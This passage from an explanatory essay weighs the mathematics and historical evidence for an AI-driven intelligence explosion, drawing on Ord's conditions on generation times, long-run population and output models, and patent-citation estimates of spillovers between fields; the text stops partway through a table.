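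Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions, because its rounds of 2, 1, 0.5, ... years add up to 4 years while computer speed doubles each round. Ord reports Moravec's observation that much slower, quadratic improvement would also be enough, with generation n running n² times as fast as the first. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to about 1.64, so infinitely many rounds would take about 3.3 years if the first took two. But a linear speed-up would not be enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually exceeds every number.

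The other condition fails for the machines whose successive improvements were 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. Even if each generation also took half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many generations fitted into four years, none would be as much as 22 percent better than the first.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time is 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In another, the generation time is 1/n^1.01 and round n adds only 1/n to A. These times sum to about 100.6, and A becomes infinite at that date.

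These examples also show that the theorem is a limited guide to what matters. If A starts at 1, the path without a singularity exceeds 10^600 after four rounds, which take just over two units of time, while the path with a singularity is still just above 500 at t = 100.

### Which loops can keep getting shorter

In the model with L = CA, the extra artificial researchers can make each round more productive, but the theorem rules out a singularity, however far r is above 1, unless they also make the rounds ever shorter. The same applies to networks of fields with a spectral radius above 1. Their equations imply a singularity only because they have help from one field reaching the next without delay.

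The delay depends on the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the shortest lags in software and the longest in chip production. Ord gives a range from seconds to decades. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that directs how the model works on a task, within seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, would take decades to design.

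A very short loop could in principle produce a singularity even if all the others were slow. But it would have to keep finding improvements without help from the slower loops, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. A system that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might improve at first, but the underlying model would stay the same and the gains would soon run out.

A more promising case, which Ord takes from Daniel Eth and Davidson, is an AI system that makes its successor faster to train. If every generation did this, generation times would keep falling. But Eth and Davidson do not suggest that developers could keep doing this indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, which he does not estimate. His argument against a singularity therefore combines a proof about what would happen if a minimum exists with a reasonable judgement that one does.

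### Measures that become infinite too easily

A measured quantity can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is Ord's mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is one divided by the error rate, so it is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten, when the system makes no mistakes.

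This is exactly hyperbolic growth with p = 2. Someone who fitted dA/dt = kA^p to the number of tasks per failure might infer strong feedback, even though reliability had only risen linearly from 90 to 100 percent.

Physicists faced the same problem with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained a mathematical singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. They took decades to establish that the coordinates produced this singularity but not the one at the black hole's centre. Ord considers the infinite time between failures to be like the singularity at the horizon, because switching to another measure removes it.

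Ord argues that METR's time horizons behave similarly. If a model has a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task, its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 7 hours. At 1 percent the time horizon is about 69 hours, and at zero it is infinite. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. The model might still lack creativity or be unable to learn from experience, and another model might do the same work with much less computing power. METR's tasks also stop at 16 hours of human work, and Ord notes that METR says the current version of its tests cannot estimate longer horizons.

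An infinite time horizon might not speed up research very much, because it describes how long a system can work without failing, not how fast it works. Algorithmic efficiency, the usual meaning of A in models of AI research, is more closely related to speed, but improving it may not be enough for every kind of problem. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. Ord suggests that on problems without such a check, even unlimited computing power might leave today's methods below human ability.

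Replacing a measure A with its logarithm does not affect whether there is a singularity, but it can change whether growth is super-exponential. If A grows as a double exponential, log A grows exponentially, so two analysts who agree on the facts could disagree about whether progress is super-exponential.

### What a finite stretch of data can settle

The convergence test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but data cover only the levels a technology has already reached. Even perfect measurements of f(A) up to A = 1,000 would be consistent both with f(A) being proportional to A beyond that point, which would produce no singularity, and with it being proportional to A², which would produce one.

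Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. Anyone who assumes a power law will conclude from the rising growth rate that a singularity is coming. But if the growth rate goes on rising by ten percentage points a month, it equals 0.1t after t months. Adding it up over time gives log A = 0.05t², and so

A(t) = exp(0.05t²)

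This path overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. In the convergence test, f(A) is proportional to A√(log A), which grows even more slowly than A log A.

A hyperbola can come close to the same data. In hyperbolic growth, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. A hyperbola with growth rates of 10 percent in month one and 30 percent in month three therefore has a rate of 15 percent in month two, compared with 20 percent in Ord's example. In month four, his example grows at 40 percent, while the hyperbola becomes infinite. With only three noisy measurements, a gap of five percentage points in one of them would be hard to detect. Longer and more precise series could rule out a particular hyperbola, but many functions with and without singularities would still fit.

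Shrinking doubling times are no more reliable as a sign of a singularity. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, each round takes a year, but A grows by a larger factor each time. Its average doubling time falls from 1 year in the first round to 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18 years in the next three. Doubling times that shrink towards zero are evidence of super-exponential growth, but a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink.

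The estimates of p and r in economic models have the same weakness. If A grows at a rate of A log A, an economist who measures the growth exponent around a given level will find 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.22 at A = 100 and 1.07 at A = 1,000,000. Both are above 1, so extrapolating a power law from either would wrongly predict a singularity. The exponent's fall towards 1 is a clue to the error. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns in AI research likewise implies a singularity only if λ and β never change.

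Any forecast that goes beyond its data, including one of steady exponential growth, faces some version of this difficulty. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against, but he gives limited weight to either, particularly near the threshold, where small errors change the prediction completely. He recommends also tracking how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall. One of his policy suggestions is to require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

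*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) also studies noise and delay. It adds chance to an equation of the Jones type to study how uncertain the date of a singularity is, how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, and what happens if new systems take time to deploy. An equation without chance or delay gives a single date and cannot be used to study any of these questions.

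### How much depends on infinity

People who model an intelligence explosion can accept most of Ord's mathematics and keep their forecasts, because those forecasts do not require anything to become infinite. Some use "singularity" to mean a rapid acceleration that continues until energy or raw materials run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defines the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

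Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a finite limit into their model. The model accounts for how close software already is to the maximum physically possible efficiency, the initial boost from automation, and the returns to research. They estimate a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. An acceleration of that size does not require a singularity or generation times close to zero.

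For such forecasts, the power law only has to hold over a limited range, and the generation time roughly indicates how wide that range is. A continuous equation works well as long as A takes much longer to double than the loop takes to complete, so the range is wider when the acceleration is milder. Suppose a round of AI research takes three months. On the path A = 10/(10 − t), with t in years, the doubling time has dropped to three months when A reaches 20. In the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, where p is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, this happens only after ten doublings, when A has risen about a thousandfold.

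Growth does not stop when the power law fails. If the first doubling in the speed explosion takes two years and no round can take less than a month, the rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, these machines are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast. The consequences may be no easier to prepare for than those of a singularity.

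Ord expects a real explosion to pass through similar phases. At first, human researchers keep A growing at a steady exponential rate. As AI does more of the research, the generation time falls towards a minimum set by how fast machines can work, and the growth rate climbs. Models that predict a singularity may fit this super-exponential phase well for a while. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the whole path looks like an S-curve.

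The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible neural network might be much worse than another kind of system using the same computing power, and the best silicon chip might be far from what physics allows. The available training data might also lack information that certain skills require. A power law with constant β can't represent these limits, because progress under it never stops.

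The fast exponential phase is the least secure part of this sequence, because it requires every round to multiply A by the same factor after the rounds have stopped getting shorter. Ord finds this plausible and allows for other patterns, but in Jones's equation with L = CA and a fixed generation time, the percentage gain per round is proportional to A^(λ−β). It stays constant only if λ equals β, which makes r exactly 1 and is another knife-edge condition. If r is below 1, growth slows even before A gets near a ceiling. If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even though the rounds no longer get shorter, but the minimum generation time still rules out a singularity. With p = 1.2, for example, the number of digits in A eventually increases by about 20 percent per round.

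## What long historical series can show

Ord's point that a finite stretch of data fits curves with and without singularities matters most when the stretch is short. Suppose a technology follows the hyperbola A(t) = 50/(50 − t), with t in years, which has a singularity at year 50. It starts at 1 and at first grows at 2 percent a year. The exponential with the same starting level and slope is e^(t/50). After ten years the hyperbola has reached 1.25 and the exponential 1.22, a difference of about 2 percent. Someone fitting an exponential to real data could also adjust its starting level and growth rate, and the best fit stays within about 0.3 percent of the hyperbola for the whole decade.

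The two original curves are 21 percent apart after 25 years, and after 40 years the hyperbola is more than twice as high. Researchers have therefore looked for acceleration in records that cover centuries or millennia. These records easily rule out a single exponential, but it is much harder to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped a few times.

### The population singularity of 2026

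The best-known attempt concerned the number of people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards of nature, and its growth rate might rise with its size, N:

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

This is the one-field equation with p = 1 + 1/k. Their fit gave k = 0.99, which makes p almost exactly 2, and the solution

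N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The historical estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 percent. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' population estimates, in billions.

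| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Soon afterwards, the formula's prediction overtook the actual population.

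Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. The formula required 2.7 percent by 1990 and 3.7 percent by 2000, but the actual rates were about 1.8 and 1.3 percent. The growth rate is now a little over 0.8 percent. The feedback had therefore stopped working about 25 years before the population fell below the curve, and population totals alone would not have shown this at the time.

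The slowdown happened because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because of famine or overcrowding. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. The formula does not include income, so it could not have predicted this.

### People produce ideas and ideas support people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives an economic explanation for the hyperbola. Its model is an early example of a coupled system, with population and technology in place of the software and chips discussed above.

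Let total output be Y = AN^a, where A is technology, N is population, and a is below 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is then AN^(a−1). In the world Thomas Malthus described, population grows until income falls to the level at which people just replace themselves, so N^(1−a) is proportional to A. If a is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

In the other direction, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population, or cN. Since population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology,

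dN/dt = [c/(1−a)] N²

which again has p = 2.

Kremer also allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. When Jones's research equation replaces the simple one, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^(λ − (1−a)β), which leads to a singularity if λ is greater than (1−a)β. With a at two thirds, the returns to research, r, need only exceed one third, compared with 1 when machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Diminishing returns were easier to overcome in a Malthusian world because every improvement in technology increased the number of potential inventors more than proportionally.

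To test the model, Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth rate in 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. When he estimated the exponent p instead of fixing it, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the sample and how he weighted the periods.

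A correlation in one rising series could have many causes, so Kremer's other test is more interesting. Melting ice raised the sea around 10,000 BC and cut several regions off from one another. If ideas come from people, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by the time Europeans restored contact around 1500. Kremer fitted the model to the Old World and calculated what it implied for the other regions.

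| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², c. 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and calendars, while Tasmania lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of mainland Australia. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the population died out. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

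That is evidence that population affects ideas, but comparing five regions cannot separate this effect from those of other differences, such as which animals and plants people could domesticate. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and it fits the Old World only if ideas respond to population more than six times as strongly as in the time series. Kremer shows that most of this second discrepancy disappears if he treats the world as a single unit and assumes it had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, but the true number is unknown.

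The model can also explain why the population singularity never came. If population takes time to respond to better technology, incomes rise in the meantime, and beyond a certain income people choose to have fewer children. New ideas then no longer lead to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same change to reconcile the great acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. On this account, the long record describes an economy in which more output led to more researchers, and it is a guide to the future only if something else, such as AI labour, restores that link.

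### A smooth curve or a few steps

World output did not stop growing when birth rates fell, so later researchers studied output instead of population. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the hyperbola with a few periods of steady exponential growth. In his May 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. In the industrial mode, which has not yet fully taken over, it doubles every 6.3 years. The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

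The step model fits better, partly because it has more adjustable numbers, about eight against three for the hyperbola. A better test is to predict data that were not used to fit the model. Hanson refitted two versions of the step model to the data up to 1900. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version, with three modes, predicted only 22-fold growth.

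The preferred version has also matched later growth poorly. Its industrial mode contributes as much as the older ones by 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year at that point. But world output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year.

Output in each of Hanson's growth modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If the next mode continues the pattern, output will double every one to three weeks, and Hanson expected the change within a century. He did not predict a singularity and thought that physical limits would soon stop such growth. Roodman observes, though, that an endless series of such steps would produce one, because each mode would last only a small fraction as long as the one before. Modelling growth as steps instead of a smooth curve therefore does not settle whether it will explode. That depends on whether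 there will be another step, and two past transitions are very little evidence for predicting one.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to the smooth curve but added chance. In his model the growth rate of output Y is, informally,

sY^B + δ + a random shock

The constant δ stands for steady gains or losses, such as wear, and p is 1 + B. A plague or an early invention changes the level of output, which then changes all later growth. The estimate of B from data covering 10,000 BC to 2019 is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

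The great confidence in these figures depends on the equation being right. Roodman says explicitly that they leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, and his own checks give reasons to doubt that structure. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 5 percent chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. Output was again unusually high relative to the model's predictions in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low at all four dates since 1990. Independent random shocks would rarely produce such runs, which look more like a step up in the nineteenth century followed by steadier growth. The model also fails badly on income per person, which becomes infinite before 6600 BC in the typical simulated history.

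In newer data, world output is still below Roodman's curve towards 2047. The curve rises by 54 percent between 2019 and 2025, but output rose by only about a fifth.

A model that fits the past well can also produce quite different futures. Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs, including natural resources that production depletes and that renew slowly. Output accelerates as before until production exhausts the resources, then collapses to zero. He takes the models' projections of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of its size.

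### How far to trust the ancient figures

All these curves rely on estimates of population or output from times when almost nobody measured either. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, calls most of the premodern data "extremely unreliable" and traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single source. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

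Kremer's table supports this doubt. It shows the population doubling from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, but growing only 56 percent, from 170 to 265 million, between the years 1 and 1000. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would have been more than twenty times higher in the later period, but it was lower. Garfinkel likewise found that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola with p = 2 from 5000 BC until a few centuries before the Industrial Revolution, though he considers the data too poor to conclude much either way.

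Output figures add little information that is independent of the population figures. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. He has few income estimates before 1500, and between them he assumes that income rose in step with population. The population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Anyone who uses these numbers to show that economies and populations drove each other may only be recovering the assumptions behind the atlas. Kremer replies that McEvedy and Jones imagined populations levelling off between major inventions, which should have biased their numbers against his model.

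Roodman tested the effect of data errors by cutting the oldest figures to 37 percent of their value, with smaller cuts for later ones, and then by raising them in the same proportions. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a bias that shrinks steadily towards the present would matter little, but the test does not cover errors in the shape of the series between its ends, and that shape is what distinguishes a smooth curve from a series of steps.

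In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output, which means p = 2, although any p above 1 gives a singularity. He also pointed out that a claim about which curve fits better has little meaning without a model of the errors, since any curve fits if the errors can be anything. He was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought the strongest part of Garfinkel's case was research with radiocarbon dates, which suggests that farming brought a separate acceleration in each region. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and says he is far from confident.

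The debate has narrowed to the period before about 1700. Growth was extremely slow in the Stone Age and is fast now, and no plausible error in the data would change that. But two or three different growth rates are enough to account for this contrast, without a law that connects them.

### Records of technology

Records of technology are shorter but usually better, because people can still test old machines or look up their specifications. In 2011, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues examined six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected steady exponential growth in all six, but could not reject super-exponential growth, in which doubling times fall.

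This is the best statistical support for Kurzweil's claim that information technology accelerates. But it has the same ambiguity as the economic data, because each long series joins several technologies. A slow exponential for mechanical calculators followed by a faster one for electronic computers also bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. In a 2007 study of the history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, which is consistent with a change from one exponential to another.

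More recent data on chips show no sign of further acceleration. In Kurzweil's chart, computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year by 2001. Epoch AI found that among 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled only every two and a half years. Kurzweil chose notable machines, while Epoch AI covered a large share of one product type, but a law of accelerating returns should not depend so heavily on which machines are counted.

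Information technology may not be typical of technology in general. In 2016, Farmer and François Lafond modeled the falling costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals and energy equipment, as exponentials with random shocks, with each technology having its own average rate. Selecting only the fastest improvers from such a group would overstate how quickly technology in general progresses.

Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie near a straight line. Roodman describes an earlier use of this approach by François Meyer, who argued in 1947 for a law of acceleration based on upswings in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between Meyer's dates are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 0.4 times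 the one before. If the pattern continued, all future upswings would occur before about 2180.

A straight line of this kind can come from the way people remember history. If someone lists one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfect line. Extending that line predicts infinitely many milestones by the time the list is written. Someone who made the same kind of list in 1500 would have predicted them by 1500. Kurzweil combined 15 lists by different people to show that he had not invented the pattern. Combining lists removes individual quirks but not a tendency that all the compilers share, such as knowing more about recent events.

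Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected 13 such lists, drew the opposite conclusion from them in 2002. He treated the gaps between milestones as a measure of how fast complexity grows, and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve. He preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change has already peaked and will now decline. His forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because the early half of an S-curve is nearly exponential and the early data don't determine its ceiling.

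Logarithmic scales also make long series harder to interpret. On a chart that runs from $1 billion to $100 trillion, a doubling of world output takes up only 6 percent of the height, so large errors look small. If time is also on a logarithmic scale, the author has to choose a date from which to count backwards. Roodman counts from 2047, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. Hanson points out that plotting growth rates against output avoids this choice but looks noisier. Such a plot is better for judging the models in this section, because they predict how the growth rate depends on the level of output.

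### Looking for early signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus worked out what signs an economy should show as information technology begins to speed up its growth, then checked for them, rather than extrapolating a curve. He uses "singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration of economic growth, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

His central quantity is θ, here the elasticity of substitution between information and conventional inputs. As information gets cheaper, its share of income rises only if θ is above 1. The economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of income, so as information's share rises, the economy's growth rate moves closer to information's much faster one.

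An input that earns 3 percent of income and grows at 20 percent a year adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth. At a share of 50 percent, it would add 10 points. The income shares of information and of capital as a whole should therefore rise, and productivity growth should speed up, well before growth explodes. Nordhaus concluded from tests of this kind that the singularity is not near. The fall in the computer share of American business income since 2000, which Jones and Tonetti report, supports the same conclusion.

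These tests improve on long historical curves because they examine the mechanism and use modern data. Their weakness is that θ may change if AI can do many more tasks than past computers could. The income shares would then start to rise, but possibly only shortly before growth did.

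## How strongly progress in one field raises progress in another

Nordhaus looked for feedback in data on the whole economy. A coupled model also needs a spillover value φ for each link between fields. Most of the evidence on these links comes from patents, because patents cite related earlier inventions.

### Turning citations into a network

Patent offices sort inventions into classes such as optics or organic chemistry. Researchers build a network of fields by counting how often patents in one class cite patents in each class, including their own, then dividing each count by the total number of citations the citing class makes. If 1,000 citations in battery patents include 600 to other battery patents, 250 to chemistry and 150 to electronics, the entries for batteries are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Knowledge flows from the cited field to the citing field, so chemistry is "upstream" of batteries.

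Each row of the resulting table adds up to 1 by construction, so the table shows only where a field's knowledge comes from. A feedback matrix would also have to show how much that knowledge matters. Two fields could have identical rows in this table even if outside discoveries doubled the pace of research in one and hardly affected the other.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested whether the network of citations between fields predicts later invention. They used 1.8 million US patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. From the 1975–1994 citations, they calculated how often each field cited a typical patent from every other field in each of the ten years after its invention. They then multiplied these rates by the number of patents the cited fields had produced to predict the number of patents in each field for each year from 1995 to 2004. For the 1997 prediction,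 for example, they weighted patents from 1990 by the rate at which seven-year-old patents had been cited in the earlier period.

Across 36 broad fields, 10 percent more expected patents went with 8 percent more actual ones, and the prediction explained 55 percent of the variation in patenting. But large fields tend to stay large, which would produce much of this fit even without spillovers. When Acemoglu and his co-authors removed each field's long-run size and the ups and downs common to all fields, 10 percent more expected patents still went with about 8.5 percent more actual ones, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The prediction now explained only 14 percent of the variation.

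The size of the effect also depends on how finely the fields are divided. Across 353 narrower classes, the same 10 percent increase was associated with only 3 to 4 percent more patents. Both calculations covered largely the same inventions, so an elasticity estimated between patent classes can't be applied directly to a model whose fields are "software" and "chips". The results hold when any single broad field is removed, but only if at least some of the computer and communication fields remain in the sample.

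Citations between fields are lopsided. Patents on computer peripherals, for example, draw more on computer communications than the reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues compared how well a field's patenting is predicted by its upstream fields, which it cites, and its downstream fields, which cite it. The upstream fields accounted for most of the predictive power. This is the study's most persuasive evidence, because if linked fields merely rose and fell together, the two groups would predict patenting about equally well.

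### Assuming the answer

Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, built a similar network from more than 36 million patents issued by over 40 authorities. About 70 percent of the citations in US patents go to other US patents, but in China, South Korea and Germany the domestic share is well below half. For most countries, then, a model of domestic research alone would leave out much of the research that helps each field advance.

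The 2023 draft of *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* describes a "pecking order" among 131 classes, with medical science, computing and basic electric elements (which includes semiconductors) at the top. Nearly all fields cite these three, which rarely cite the fields lower down. Help in only one direction does not change the threshold for a singularity, so any strong loop would probably have to run among the central fields. Computing and semiconductors are both central, which weakly supports the idea of a loop between them.

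The growth model that Liu and Ma attach to this network cannot say whether such a loop is strong enough. Let q_i be the stock of knowledge in field i, s_i the number of scientists working there, and ω_ij the share of the field's citations that go to field j. New innovations in the field are

n_i = (constant) × s_i × q_1^ω_i1 × q_2^ω_i2 × ...

and the growth rate of q_i is μ log(n_i/q_i), where μ is another constant. Because the shares add up to 1, doubling the knowledge in every field exactly doubles n_i. The ratio n_i/q_i stays the same, and so does the growth rate. A fixed number of scientists can therefore sustain the same growth forever, which puts the network exactly at the threshold. Liu and Ma say that this assumption of constant returns "implies sustained and nonexplosive growth".

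Suppose instead that the exponents add up to W and that all fields are alike. The equation for log q becomes

d(log q)/dt = μ[constant + (W − 1) log q]

With W = 0.9, knowledge approaches a ceiling, whereas a power law would have given endless but slowing growth. With W = 1.1, q follows a double exponential and never reaches a singularity, whereas a power law would have reached one. So the outcome depends on the form of the equation as well as on the sum of the exponents. Liu and Ma chose their form because it is convenient to solve.

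That choice is reasonable for studying how a country should divide its researchers among fields, because the answer depends mainly on the relative strength of the links between them. The paper estimates that the best division would be worth 8 percent more consumption at every point in time in the United States and 5.6 percent more in Japan. But the model is not evidence that coupled fields don't explode.

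### An estimate just below the threshold

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, estimated the sum instead of fixing it. In their model the stock of knowledge K_i in field i obeys

dK_i/dt = (constant) × R_i^λ × K_1^(κw_i1) × K_2^(κw_i2) × ...

R_i is research effort, the w's are citation shares, and κ (kappa) is the combined elasticity of new knowledge to all existing knowledge, including the field's own. (They call it β.) In the notation used here, the spillover φ_ij is κw_ij and diminishing returns β_i are 1 − κw_ii. If every field makes the same share w of its citations to itself, the spectral radius is

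κ(1 − w)/(1 − κw)

which is above 1 when κ is above 1. With w = 0.6 and κ = 0.94, for example, it is 0.86.

Fitting the model to the growth of patenting in about 650 fields, using 9.8 million US patents, gave a κ of 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten, with standard errors below 0.01. Taken at face value, these estimates put technology as a whole below the threshold but close to it. Small differences in κ near the threshold imply large differences in long-run growth. If λ is 1 and research effort grows by 1 percent a year in every field, knowledge eventually grows by 6.7 percent a year with κ = 0.85 and by 16.7 percent with κ = 0.94.

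However, the method would find a high κ even without spillovers if a common cause changed growth in every field. It compares each field's growth with that of its neighbours over the same period, and the main specification has a constant for each field but none for each period. Suppose no field helps any other, but patenting everywhere grows by 2 percent a year in one decade and 6 percent in the next, perhaps because the law changed. Every field then grows exactly as fast as its neighbours, and the equation fits perfectly with κ = 1. A common cause therefore pushes the estimate towards 1, the value that separates stable growth from explosive growth, and the small standard errors do not rule out this bias.

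Pichler and his co-authors found evidence that fields that cite one another grow alike, beyond any trend common to all fields. When they rewired the citation links at random 1,000 times, the correlation between a field's growth and its neighbours' growth fell to about zero. But fields that cite one another may also share causes that unrelated fields don't. An increase in the price of oil could bring money into batteries, solar cells and electric motors at once, even if advances in one contributed nothing to the others.

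Pichler and colleagues also used the network model to predict patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017 from data up to 2002. Its average error, as a percentage of the actual number of patents, was 20 points lower than that of separate forecasts for each field, and its forecasts were better for 63 percent of fields. When the model was given the neighbouring fields' actual future growth, the improvement in average error was 28 points. Some of this gain may come from averaging, since using information from related fields reduces noise whatever the reason for their similarity.

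### Patents and performance

The growth equations describe how well a technology works, which patents measure indirectly at best. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) points out that patent law and examination procedures also influence citations. It instead measures links between fields by comparing the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021. Text does not depend on what an examiner chose to cite, but similar wording by itself doesn't show which field helped the other.

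A more serious problem is that patent counts may not track improvements in performance. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, discuss data on 28 technologies that improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. In an earlier study of these technologies, Benson and Magee found no correlation between how fast a technology improved and either how many patents it had or how much outside knowledge those patents used. If more patents don't go with faster improvement, there is no simple way to convert an effect on patenting into a value of φ.

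Outside knowledge may still be useful. All 28 technologies relied on it heavily, so the data show little about how a technology would progress without it. Benson and Magee compared science and invention to a rising sea that lifts every field, and attributed the differences in speed to the technologies themselves.

Basnet and Magee turned this picture into a model. All inventors draw on one pool of operating ideas, such as sending light down a fibre by reflecting it off the inside walls. In each time step, every idea gets on average one chance to combine with another. If a quarter of these attempts succeed, 100 ideas form 50 pairs and produce 12.5 new ones, so the pool grows by 12.5 percent per step. The growth is exponential, with p = 1, but only because the number of attempts rises with the number of ideas. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that progress would stall without this growing effort.

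The number of possible combinations is also limited. If an invention can use each basic principle only once, n principles allow 2^n − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five principles and 1,023 for ten. New principles come from science, and each one roughly doubles the number of possible inventions. Science in turn needs instruments. Better lenses, for example, led to better telescopes, which led to new astronomy. The model therefore limits scientific understanding to a level proportional to the pool of operating ideas.

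In the simulations, science yields a new principle each time scientific understanding grows by a certain factor. The table shows the pool's average growth per step for different factors and starting numbers of principles.

| Principles at the start | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 6% | 4% |
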